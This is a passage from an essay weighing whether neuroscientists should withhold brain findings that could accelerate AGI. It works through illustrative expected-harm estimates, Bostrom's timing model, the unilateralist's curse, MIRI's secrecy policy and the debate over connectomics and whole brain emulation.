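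These numbers are illustrative, and different ones could reverse the conclusion. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI prevented a tenth of those deaths, having it nine hours sooner would save about 6,000 lives, which would offset most of the 8,000 lost. But if an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by a percentage point, the loss rises to 80,000 lives, far more than the 6,000 saved. The postdoc therefore has to estimate how much extra time would lower the risk. Someone who thinks safety researchers are making progress should be more reluctant to take the job than someone who thinks they are stuck.

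If he is worried enough about AI to have considered a safety career, he should probably turn this job down. He has other options, and the company mainly aims to discover the things about the brain that Byrnes hopes people will learn last. A job testing how its models change after release would be different, provided he could delay a launch if he found a problem. He should ask about that before he signs, because a company with $500 million from investors will be under pressure to release a product.

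### Open data

A colleague of his records from the same neurons in mouse cortex for weeks while the animals learn a task. She doesn't want to work for Flourish, but she puts her recordings in a public archive, where the company can download them. ccli's *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* describes several such resources, including the DANDI archive and the databases of the International Brain Laboratory, which got laboratories around the world to train large numbers of mice on the same kind of task. Open data let other scientists check results, and they save animals because one experiment can answer several questions. Many funders also expect researchers to share their data.

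AI companies already take part in this work. HHMI Janelia, a research institute in Virginia, mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly with Google and other partners, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Bain and McCay argue that data from neurotechnology will also feed AI. Consumer devices could eventually produce far more data than laboratories do, though much of it would be of little use for understanding how the cortex learns. A wristband like Meta's, for instance, picks up electrical signals from arm muscles.

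For most datasets, sharing is still clearly right. Another set of visual cortex recordings adds little to what MICrONS and others have published, and Flourish can pay for its own experiments. The colleague's data are more sensitive because they show activity before, during and after learning, which a wiring map doesn't show. If she also measured how individual synapses changed, her data would come close to supplying the half that Flourish's project is missing.

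A licence that forbids commercial use wouldn't help much, because it might stop the company from selling a copy of the data but not from learning a principle from them. She could release the recordings that support her published claims and give the rest to researchers who apply and explain what they want to study. This takes time and would annoy some colleagues, so it is worth doing only for data that would save a company years of work, not for recordings that any well-funded laboratory could repeat in six months.

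### Synaptic learning rules in a university

The head of the eight-person laboratory has the hardest choice of the three. She studies the rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken, in order to explain how the cortex learns to predict. The history of her subject is mostly reassuring. In the late 1990s, experimenters found that many synapses grow stronger if a signal arrives a few thousandths of a second before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. Thousands of papers followed, and the rule has inspired some experimental low-power chips, but the companies that build the largest language models train them by backpropagation.

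One exception is a method for reducing forgetting that the computational neuroscientist Friedemann Zenke and two colleagues at Stanford University published in 2017, the same year as Kirkpatrick's. In their method, which anyone could use, each artificial synapse records how much it has contributed to past tasks.

Such ideas may also move from neuroscience into AI faster than they did in the past. Fukushima had to read about the cat's cortex, see its relevance and build a program more or less by himself. Flourish employs people to look for findings of this kind, and an AI agent can turn a paper's equations into working code and test them in an afternoon. A rule that would once have gone untested for eighteen years might now be tested within a week of publication. Most rules would still fail the test, because a rule that fits the brain's slow, noisy cells usually has no advantage on a graphics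 chip.

She doesn't need to abandon the subject on this evidence. If she thinks one rule in a thousand would help AI developers, stopping all her work would prevent very little harm and would end her students' projects. She can choose among questions instead. Research on how learning fails in epilepsy or after a stroke is more useful to patients than to Flourish, while research on how the cortex keeps old memories as it forms new ones is close to what the company is looking for. If she does study memory, she should decide in advance which findings would worry her, such as a rule that lets a large artificial network learn a second task without losing the first.

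## When to withhold a finding: Seth Herd's unpublished theories

Seth Herd built neural network models of human thought in Randall O'Reilly's laboratory from 1999, when he joined as a doctoral student, until 2022. On his LessWrong profile, he writes that he became concerned about AGI around 2004 and grew more and more reluctant to publish his full theories in case people used them to speed up AI. He now works full time on alignment at the Astera Institute, where Byrnes also works.

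### What he held back

In *My research agenda and work*, Herd (2026) outlines the main theory he withheld. Billions of neurons work at the same time, yet people think through a hard problem one step at a time. Herd proposes that the neurons representing the current thought tire as they use up their resources, and others then take over. Which ones take over depends on the whole pattern of activity just before, so a thought about rain might lead to one about an umbrella. A second system, roughly a copy of the one that selects movements, lets the brain choose a useful next thought instead of drifting to a merely related one.

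Herd didn't publish his theory at first because it was too vague and didn't fit the laboratory's funding. He later decided to withhold it on purpose, out of fear of AGI. He still published a good deal of the detail. A 2013 paper with colleagues presented small computer models of how brain systems could select thoughts strategically, and a 2021 paper on decision-making developed the idea. He writes that neuroscientists love mechanistic detail and care less about comprehensive theories, so he could publish the parts without the general theory connecting them.

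Herd now thinks the theory wouldn't have sped up AI, because language models have overtaken brain-like approaches. AI researchers reached step-by-step reasoning without him. In 2022 a team at Google showed that language models solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps, and in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to do this at length. Withholding the theory probably didn't delay anything. It could still have been a reasonable decision, since nobody in 2010 could have known that language models would overtake brain-like approaches. But Herd was the only judge of how dangerous the theory was, and he admits to being biased. He writes that his work may be about as close as anyone has come to explaining the brain's most impressive abilities.

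### Ideas that help both sides

Herd has published much more freely since he left neuroscience. In a 2023 post, he described how developers might add memory and executive function, the ability to plan and manage one's own thinking, to language models. He wanted to predict where alignment would fail, but a developer could read the post as a list of things to build. His 2026 overview also covers how hippocampal replay helps the brain limit forgetting. Flourish would like to copy that ability, but the explanation has been in textbooks for decades, so repeating it gives the company almost nothing.

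Herd increasingly suspects that safety researchers should help develop human-like language model agents, because other kinds of AGI look harder to align. He still hasn't started building them, because too few people have criticised the idea carefully for him to know whether it is wishful thinking.

In February Herd published *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* (Herd, 2026), a post about an idea that plainly helps both AI capabilities and alignment. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as double-checking an argument before relying on it. Herd argues that better metacognition would stop language models from producing "slop", convincing text that is wrong, and so make them more useful for alignment research. He relies partly on a 2025 study in which Kargupta and colleagues compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same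 problems. The people spent far more time organising their thoughts. The models had many of the right skills but often failed to use them, which Herd takes as a sign that their capabilities could easily be improved.

He explains in a footnote why he published anyway. Other people are already working on metacognition, his post would speed them up only slightly, and he thinks it is probably good if error-catching improves faster than other abilities. He concedes that nobody can know, and that even a small speedup could be disastrous and even a small gain in safety could be decisive.

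The safety benefit is also open to doubt. *Anti-slop interventions*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that it hardly matters whether AI systems fail to solve alignment by writing slop, admitting ignorance or being misaligned, because people will build superintelligence regardless. If the systems can't solve the problem, better error-checking would add much less safety than Herd hopes, but it would still increase capability.

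In his post, Herd also advises researchers on how to decide whether to publish. They should estimate the stakes to judge how long to spend on the decision, predict the effects on both safety and capability, and read and talk to people. They should then check themselves for two biases. Wanting recognition inclines them to publish, while overestimating what their idea could do for AI inclines them to keep it secret. The second bias is easy to miss because it is flattering to believe that one's theory is too dangerous to publish.

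### Information hazards

Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that sorted such risks into types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as that splitting atoms might power a bomb, which a capable person could develop without being given the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many public facts matter.

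The type of hazard affects what a scientist can usefully withhold. Suppose the head of the cortex laboratory discovers how the cortex protects old memories. If a working program also needs a dozen constants that took her years to measure, she can publish the principle and withhold the constants. If an engineer could write the program from the principle alone, withholding the constants achieves little. Herd's post on metacognition is mostly an attention hazard, since anyone could already read the studies he cites. Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. If the laboratory head announces that her result is too dangerous to publish, Flourish will know where to look.

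### A rule for withholding

The expected harm of publishing a finding is roughly:

q × a × m × (1 − s)

Here q is the chance that AI developers can use the finding, a is the number of months by which it would then bring AGI forward, m is the expected number of deaths caused by each of those months, and s is the chance that somebody else will publish the finding soon anyway. The scientist should compare the result with the medical, scientific and safety benefits that the world would lose if she kept quiet.

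Those benefits must also be multiplied by 1 − s, because patients would gain from a rival's paper too. A high s therefore makes the decision matter less to the world, but it doesn't change whether the benefits exceed the harms. It also doesn't reduce what the scientist and her students lose if she stays silent. If others are almost sure to publish, she should usually publish too, because withholding would deprive her student of a thesis chapter and protect hardly anyone.

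We can estimate m using the assumptions from the example of the postdoc's job at Flourish, which are that a year's acceleration raises the chance that AI kills 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points and that AGI prevents a tenth of ordinary deaths. A month's acceleration then causes about 670,000 expected deaths and prevents 500,000, so m is about 170,000. Like the other inputs, this is illustrative.

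Suppose the laboratory head discovers a rule that lets a large artificial network learn a second task without losing the first, a result she had decided in advance would worry her. She puts q at 20%, a at two months and s at 30%. The expected harm from publishing is then equivalent to 0.2 × 2 × 170,000 × 0.7 = 47,600 deaths. Suppose also that the rule is worth as much to patients as 50 typical years of neuroscience, or 1,200 lives, and would save safety researchers 20 years of work, worth 7,000 lives under the middle inputs. After multiplying by 0.7, the benefit is about 5,700 lives. She should withhold the rule, and would reach the same answer with any m above about 20,000.

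Her laboratory has another paper ready on how a synaptic learning rule breaks down in epileptic tissue. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI developers can use it, that it would bring AGI forward by at most three days, and that s is 50%. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.1 × 170,000 × 0.5, or 8.5 lives. If doctors learn from the paper to give an existing drug at a better time, and this saves 300 lives, the expected benefit is 300 × 0.5, or 150 lives. Withholding the paper would be a mistake even if m were ten times as large.

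A scientist can get almost any answer from this formula by adjusting q, so she should write down her estimates before she knows how exciting the result is. The formula is more useful for ruling things out, because q × a is so small for most neuroscience papers that nobody needs to consider m. For the few remaining papers, the answer depends mainly on whether m is positive.

### Whether a later AGI is safer

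The usual argument for delay is that safety researchers, companies and governments would use the extra time well. A field that has always grown by 25% a year adds about a third of a doubling to its total work each year. By the earlier calculations, the extra safety research from a year's delay would alone lower the risk by 0.16 percentage points under the favourable inputs and 0.02 points under the middle inputs. A reduction of a full point would have to come mostly from other changes, such as enforceable safety rules or companies learning to contain the agents they are testing.

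People would also die while waiting for AGI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, roughly 5 million a month, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. The table gives m, the expected number of lives lost for each month that AGI comes sooner. m is negative where an earlier AGI saves lives overall.

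| Fall in risk from a year's delay | AGI prevents a tenth of deaths | AGI prevents nearly all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | −370,000 | −4.9 million |
| 0.1 points | 170,000 | −4.3 million |
| 1 point | 6.2 million | 1.7 million |

If AGI would prevent nearly all deaths, m is positive only when a year's delay cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. The case for withholding a useful finding is therefore weak for someone who expects AGI to cure ageing and thinks extra time would do little for safety.

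Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 if they survive the launch, since their yearly risk of death would then stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

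He then lets the risk fall with time. Let h₀ be the yearly chance of dying before AGI (1 in 40), h₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), p₀ the initial risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is:

(1/r) × ln[p₀(h₀ + r) / (h₀ − h₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. When the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. The best delay in the model is then a little over nine years for an initial risk of 50%, about eight months for 20%, and zero below about 19%. At an initial risk of 5%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes more than 37% of the remaining risk each year.

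The model overstates the harm of a short delay. Its constant 1 in 40 annual chance of death gives the right average life expectancy, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year, not 2.5%. With the actual death rate, a brief delay at a risk of 5% is worthwhile if safety work removes about 12% of the remaining risk a year. That is still a faster reduction than either set of inputs above implies for research alone.

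The result also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Including future generations makes extinction far worse than any number of ordinary deaths, so m is much more likely to be positive. Even people who care only about those now alive may want their children to outlive them, which life expectancy doesn't measure. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder worried that it would be rational for selfish developers who value their own survival to accept even more risk, so the people who decide when to launch may not choose the delay that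 is best for everyone else.

Extra time also helps safety research more at some stages than others. Like Byrnes, Bostrom thinks this research will be easier with a real AGI to test, so he expects the fastest progress just after AGI exists but before its developers release it widely. He therefore advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Withholding a brain finding prolongs the first stage, which he would shorten in many of his scenarios. But if competing companies would release AGI as soon as they had it, there would be no pause, and the months before AGI exists may be the only time available for this research.

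The argument that delay helps less careful developers applies more to a pause by careful AI companies than to a neuroscientist's silence, because a finding she withholds is unavailable to careless companies too. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, including work moving to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative states or military programmes. These dangers would apply to the neuroscientist's silence if a careless company found the rule by itself and kept it secret. But publishing gives the rule to everybody. If the leading company is careful and a few months ahead, rivals might use her paper to catch up, and the leader would lose time it could have spent on safety.

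A neuroscientist with no firm view on any of this shouldn't treat m as zero. Even if she gives the positive and negative values equal weight, their average could be far from zero. But she should withhold a finding only if she can say what the extra months would be used for.

### The unilateralist's curse

The formula assumes that one person decides, but often several laboratories make the same discovery and any of them can publish. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that when each member of such a group decides independently, the group acts too often, even if everyone wants what is best for the world. In one of their examples, a team accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most members think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

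Suppose each researcher's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error, and each publishes if their estimate is above zero. The errors follow a bell curve, and publishing is harmful by one standard deviation, about the size of a typical error. A researcher then publishes only if their error is more than one standard deviation too optimistic, which has a 16% chance of happening. With five researchers, the chance that none publishes is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one does is 58%. With ten researchers, it is 82%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because they valued the item more than everyone else did.

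*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) proposes that people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide. If the five researchers talk to one another and average their estimates, most of the random error cancels, and the chance that they publish the harmful finding falls from 58% to about 1%. If they can't talk, each can demand stronger evidence. When each publishes only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.8 standard deviations, the group's chance of publishing falls back to about 16%.

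That stricter standard can wrongly stop people from publishing. Suppose publishing is beneficial by one standard deviation, and the laboratory head is the only person with the finding but thinks four others have it. She would publish with a probability of 84% if she followed her own judgement, but 57% under the stricter standard. Requiring everyone's agreement is worse. If five co-authors each have a veto, the same paper appears only 42% of the time.

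Averaging also works only if people make different mistakes. Five friends who learned about AI risk from the same essays may share an error, so asking all five may be little better than asking one. A consensus among people who stand to gain from silence deserves even less weight. An employee who finds that her company hid a dangerous test result shouldn't keep quiet just because most of her colleagues would.

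*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, which Bostrom and his co-authors concede. Science has gained a great deal from people who published against the wishes of their peers. This is a strong argument against conforming in general, but a weaker one for publishing a finding that could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe, because the benefits of past dissent don't show how often taking such a risk would turn out well. The principle is most useful when several people have the same finding, publication can't be reversed and the harm would fall on everyone. If any of these conditions is missing, the laboratory head should ask for advice and then trust her own judgement.

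### Steps short of secrecy

The easiest way to keep a finding from AI developers is not to look for it. At the planning stage, no student depends on the result, nobody can leak it, and the laboratory can use the same equipment to study another question. But the neuroscientist has to guess what she would have found, and she may avoid research that would have been harmless and useful to patients.

Delaying publication by six months holds AI developers back by six months at most. The delay is worthwhile if she has a plan for using the time, such as letting safety researchers test how a model changes when it learns by the new rule. Without a plan, it mainly delays benefits to patients and increases the chance that a competitor publishes first.

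She could also publish how synapses change in mice and leave out the simulation in which the rule helped a large artificial network. Herd did something like this with his papers of 2013 and 2021. This works best when the biology is hard to turn into a program, which is less often true now that AI agents can do much of the work. If leaving out the simulation cut q from 20% to 5%, the expected harm would fall to 11,900 lives, still about twice the benefit. The paper should be accurate and say that she has left some work out, so that readers don't mistake it for the whole study.

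Sharing the finding privately gives safety researchers most of the benefit, but each recipient might pass it on. If each of five people has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is 23%. So before sending the rule, she should ask what the recipient would do with it, and leave out anything they don't need.

She can ask for advice by describing what the rule achieves without explaining how it works. She can consult an AI engineer, a doctor who treats memory disorders and someone who doubts that AGI is near. The engineer can tell her whether developers already have something better, which might settle whether to withhold the finding.

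Such a conversation can persuade one researcher to withhold work, but it may not stop others from releasing something similar. In 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version because it feared misuse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to reproduce the model and said he would release his copy. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies AI risk. Two researchers from Brown University released their own version that August, and OpenAI published the original in November.

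### What secrecy costs

A secret theory gets little criticism. Herd's account of serial thought was vague when he first set it aside, and hostile reviewers might have made it precise or shown it was wrong. If the laboratory head's learning rule works only because of an error in her code, outsiders could find the error within weeks of publication. Until someone finds it, the safety researchers she told in confidence may base their plans on a false result.

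Withholding a finding hurts some careers more than others. O'Reilly let Herd spend most of his time reading and thinking, and the models Herd did publish gave funders evidence of progress. The postdoc couldn't work that way. One missing paper might keep him from getting his next job, while it would barely affect a tenured professor. If she decides to withhold their joint result, she should find him another project he can publish and explain the gap in his publications in her reference letter, without revealing the finding.

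Other laboratories may also repeat the work. A competitor could spend three years and use hundreds of mice to discover a rule that she has already found but not published. If the competitor then publishes it, the same research will have been funded twice, and the only benefit of withholding it will be a delay.

### Non-disclosure policies in AI safety

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, tried secrecy on a larger scale. Yudkowsky's arguments had first persuaded Herd, around 2004, that alignment was crucial and difficult. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its new results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was trying to understand intelligent systems at a basic level, and feared that success might also help people build them.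 Soares added that researchers think more freely when they don't have to ask whether each idea is safe to share.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. They weren't sure whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since many open research programmes fail too. But it kept outsiders from helping to find the fault, and it left donors with little to judge the work by while it was going on. Outsiders also can't tell whether the unpublished results would have helped AI developers, so the policy's benefit is as uncertain as its harm. MIRI has since turned mainly to public warnings and policy.

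Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, a London AI company that published its own policy on information hazards in 2022. The policy sorts information into three levels: secret (named individuals only), private (particular groups) and public. Staff don't have to work out each time whom they may talk to about a project. Conjecture has continued to publish some research, but it described its main safety proposal, cognitive emulation, only in outline, and outsiders have had trouble judging whether it would make AI safer.

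Nearly all the laboratory head's results are harmless, so she could adapt these policies but, unlike MIRI, publish by default. She could list a few kinds of finding that require a discussion first, such as a learning rule that improves a large artificial network. The list should include someone outside the laboratory to consult and a date for reviewing anything she withholds, since a finding that seems dangerous may later become obsolete, as Herd's theory did. New students should see the list before they join, while they can still choose a different project.

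## Connectomics and whole brain emulation

A scientist who maps brains can't judge findings one at a time as easily as the head of the cortex laboratory can, because a finished map may contain things that nobody has looked for yet, and anyone can download it once it is public. Maps are also the starting point for whole brain emulation, which some people worried about AI have seen as a safe route to general intelligence and others see as dangerous.

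### What a connectome records and leaves out

Researchers make a connectome from a dead brain. They preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. AI software traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The map shows each neuron's shape, the neurons it connects to and the size of each synapse.

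*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that these images contain very little information about molecules. They don't show which receptors a synapse has, which help determine how strongly it acts, or which ion channels a neuron has, which help determine how readily it fires. Expansion microscopy can recover some of this information. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel and swell it until the synapses are far enough apart for a light microscope to show them, along with labels attached to particular proteins.

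The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, and biologists published the first map of their connections in 1986. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act this way.

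A map is also a snapshot, so it can't reveal the rule by which synapses change during learning. The microscope images Flourish plans to make have the same limitation.

### From worm to mouse

| Animal | Neurons | Best maps at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten datasets, from different individuals |
| Fruit fly | About 166,700 in a male's central nervous system | Whole brains, and the male's whole central nervous system |
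| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, proofreading under way |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain |

The fly figure comes from a map of a male fly that Janelia and Google helped produce. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes this map. In the human sample, proofreaders have fully corrected only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

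Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron in total. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods reduce the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to around $400–600 million, or $6 to $9 per neuron. The $7 million mouse map hoped for in the Amaranth roadmap, which would use molecular barcodes, would cost 10 cents per neuron.

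Recording neural activity is further behind than mapping the brain. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, half the neurons in the worm and 1% in the mouse. They can spend years imaging a dead brain under a microscope, but they can only record activity while the animal is alive, so maps of large brains will probably exist long before complete recordings.

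Computers are a smaller obstacle. Simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which four to eight of the largest graphics chips of 2025 could provide. Moving signals between the chips fast enough would be harder.

### What an emulation needs besides the map

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation can produce the right outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them for the same internal reasons as the original. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

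To emulate a person's brain, a program would have to reproduce how each kind of neuron turns its inputs into signals. It would also need the rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken, or the emulated person could never form a new memory. Some of these changes take hours or days, because the cell has to switch on genes, make proteins and grow or withdraw connections. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs. Hormones might be essential, and so might glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

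Since nobody can record a whole human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts what it does, then applying those predictions to larger brains. There is some evidence that this can work. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in part of the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But an emulation that learns would also have to predict how that strength changes over time, which is a different problem.

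The website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that a faithful emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a bee, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. One of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two estimates aren't independent.

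### Claims of emulated flies

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, rubbed its front legs together and drank. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company's claim that this was the first time a whole-brain emulation with a body had produced multiple behaviours.

The brain was a model that Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and colleagues had published in 2024, with more than 125,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections. The 95% accuracy mentioned in news reports is for that 2024 model, which had no body. The new part was the link between brain and body, and Eon hadn't released the code for it, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Libero.it's *Il cervello di un moscerino “trasferito” su un chip* adds that no peer-reviewed study had confirmed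 that the behaviour came from the wiring alone. Eon also drew on research into how flies coordinate their body parts, as NTV's *Bilim insanları bir sinek beynini gerçekten bilgisayara yükledi mi?* (2026) reports. If the body's software can already coordinate six legs, the brain model may only have to supply the command to walk.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Nobody has yet published a map of more than a tiny part of a mouse's brain, so this timeline is very optimistic unless the company has a much faster way to map brains.

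A second wave of fly demonstrations followed the release of the male fly's map. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that programmers connected the map to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Programmers also connected it to Beat Saber, in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations he could check didn't complete the loop from sensing to moving. The programmer of the Beat Saber fly said he had trained it too heavily on one track, and it couldn't play others.

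These programmers used machine learning to fill in what a public map of the fly brain lacked. The resulting program can play one song and does not work like a fly. It is harmless, but one argument against emulation research is that AI developers would do the same with maps of much more capable brains.

### The case that emulation research does harm

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made this argument in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful*, which he posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum after Flourish raised its money in 2026. He says he is nowhere near an expert in neuroscience, but he has experience publishing AI safety research that might speed up AI. He co-wrote a paper on logical induction that he now thinks probably shouldn't have been published.

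Benson-Tilsen would welcome a finished emulation because an emulated person would start with human values, could think faster than other people and improve their own mind, and might then find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. Salamon had earlier presented joint work with Carl Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which treated emulation as an unstable stage that might still help people build safe AI.

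Benson-Tilsen objects to the partial emulations that researchers would have to produce before a whole brain emulation. A partial emulation could be as limited as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or just the knowledge needed to write one. Human intelligence depends on many such elements, and a project could succeed with some but fail with others.

Some elements are also much harder to model than others. An electrode can reach the surface of the brain more easily than its centre. An electrical spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so researchers can record thousands in an afternoon, while a change in gene activity may take hours. The cortex repeats similar circuits over a large area, but the hypothalamus consists of many small groups of neurons that have little in common. A project would therefore probably spend years with good models of some parts and nothing usable for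 the rest.

Researchers who want a working program could fill the gaps with machine learning, leaving the unknown parts adjustable and training the whole model until it matched recordings or did something useful. Two prominent fly models published in 2024 used this kind of training. However, many more settings would make a program capable than would make it human. Benson-Tilsen imagines one that behaves like a person for 30 seconds and then drifts, because the rules it learns by came from the training and not from the brain. The program would be more capable, but researchers would have lost their reason to trust it, and AI companies could copy the method.

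Some supporters of whole brain emulation hope to model one neuron or piece of cortex very well and copy the model millions of times. That would make emulation easier, but a component that works throughout the cortex would also be extremely useful to an AI developer. Others would copy only the fast electrical activity and leave out the slow changes behind learning. This would give developers less to use, but Benson-Tilsen thinks an emulation that stays accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as existing language models.

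A secret project could in principle keep its partial results from AI companies. But it would need many specialists for many years, and people who left would take with them the methods and the knowledge that they work. A "copy only" project would scan a brain, run the copy without trying to understand it, and destroy everything if it failed. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think this is practical, because the team would have to test small pieces before it could run a whole brain, and a machine that can copy a whole cortex can also copy part of one. Byrnes also doubts that copying without understanding would work. He points out that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine.

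It is less certain that AI developers would use the pieces. Developers have seldom needed recent brain research, as the history of DeepMind's Atari program suggests. Benson-Tilsen agrees but says neuroscience hasn't yet advanced far enough to offer them much. He points to Flourish and to Astera Neuro, a similarly funded effort at the foundation that employs Byrnes, as groups that would use better data immediately. These groups are good evidence that people would try to use the data, but not that they would succeed.

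One commenter argued that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, so leaks from emulation research hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answered that if the brain has nothing to add to AI, an emulated person would have no decisive advantage over AI either. This is a good reply to anyone who wants an emulation that can outthink machines, but it works less well against someone who would trust a human mind more than an equally able machine.

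### How likely full success has to be

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of getting only part of the way, which is worth −1, and a probability w of producing a complete emulation, which is worth +10. Otherwise it achieves nothing and does no harm. Its expected value is:

10w − 0.6

The project is worth doing only if w is above 6%. These numbers are illustrative. Earlier, we used a figure of 0.1 percentage points for how much a year's acceleration raises the risk that AI kills everyone. If −1 stands for that increase, +10 stands for a fall of one percentage point. For someone who puts the whole risk at 2%, even an emulation that removed it entirely would be worth only +20, so w would still have to exceed 3%.

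The emulation also has to arrive before AGI. If researchers have a 30% chance of ever succeeding, and a 10% chance of beating AGI if they do, w is only 3%. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo whose author used Claude extensively for rough calculations, concludes that emulations are unlikely to compete with AI and that funding them before AGI is probably not cost-effective.

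Even a complete emulation might be worth less than +10. One of Benson-Tilsen's commenters feared that people who could copy and improve themselves would have enormous power over everyone else. In *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours warns that digital people, who don't age, could make a totalitarian government permanent, and is unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good. If a quarter of successful emulations led to an outcome worth −10, the average value of success would fall to +5 and the threshold would rise to 12%.

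Partial success may also be less harmful than the example assumes. Raising the risk by 0.1 percentage points means 8 million expected deaths. If the maps and models also cut the burden of neurological disease by 1% for 30 years, they would save the equivalent of about 3.3 million lives. That would make the value of partial success about −0.6 and the threshold 3.5%. A 1% cut is a lot to expect from one project, but a purely medical benefit doesn't depend on anyone completing an emulation.

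Benson-Tilsen himself lists conditions under which the work could be good. If Flourish or Astera Neuro had already found the dangerous algorithms but not yet built a dangerous AI with them, an emulation project would reveal little new, and it might be worth racing to finish one. In the example, if partial success were worth only −0.1, w would need to be only 0.6%. He also allows that AI developers may find partial emulations harder to use than he expects, that an emulation without learning could be both easy and useful, and that connectomics alone may do more good than harm.

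### The case for mapping

Byrnes argued in 2023 that better connectomics would help AI safety more than capabilities. On his theory, a map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, much as a list of connection strengths records what an artificial network has learned. It reveals little about how the learning happened. In the comments on his essay, he added that tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex, so an AI developer would learn little more from a whole-brain map.

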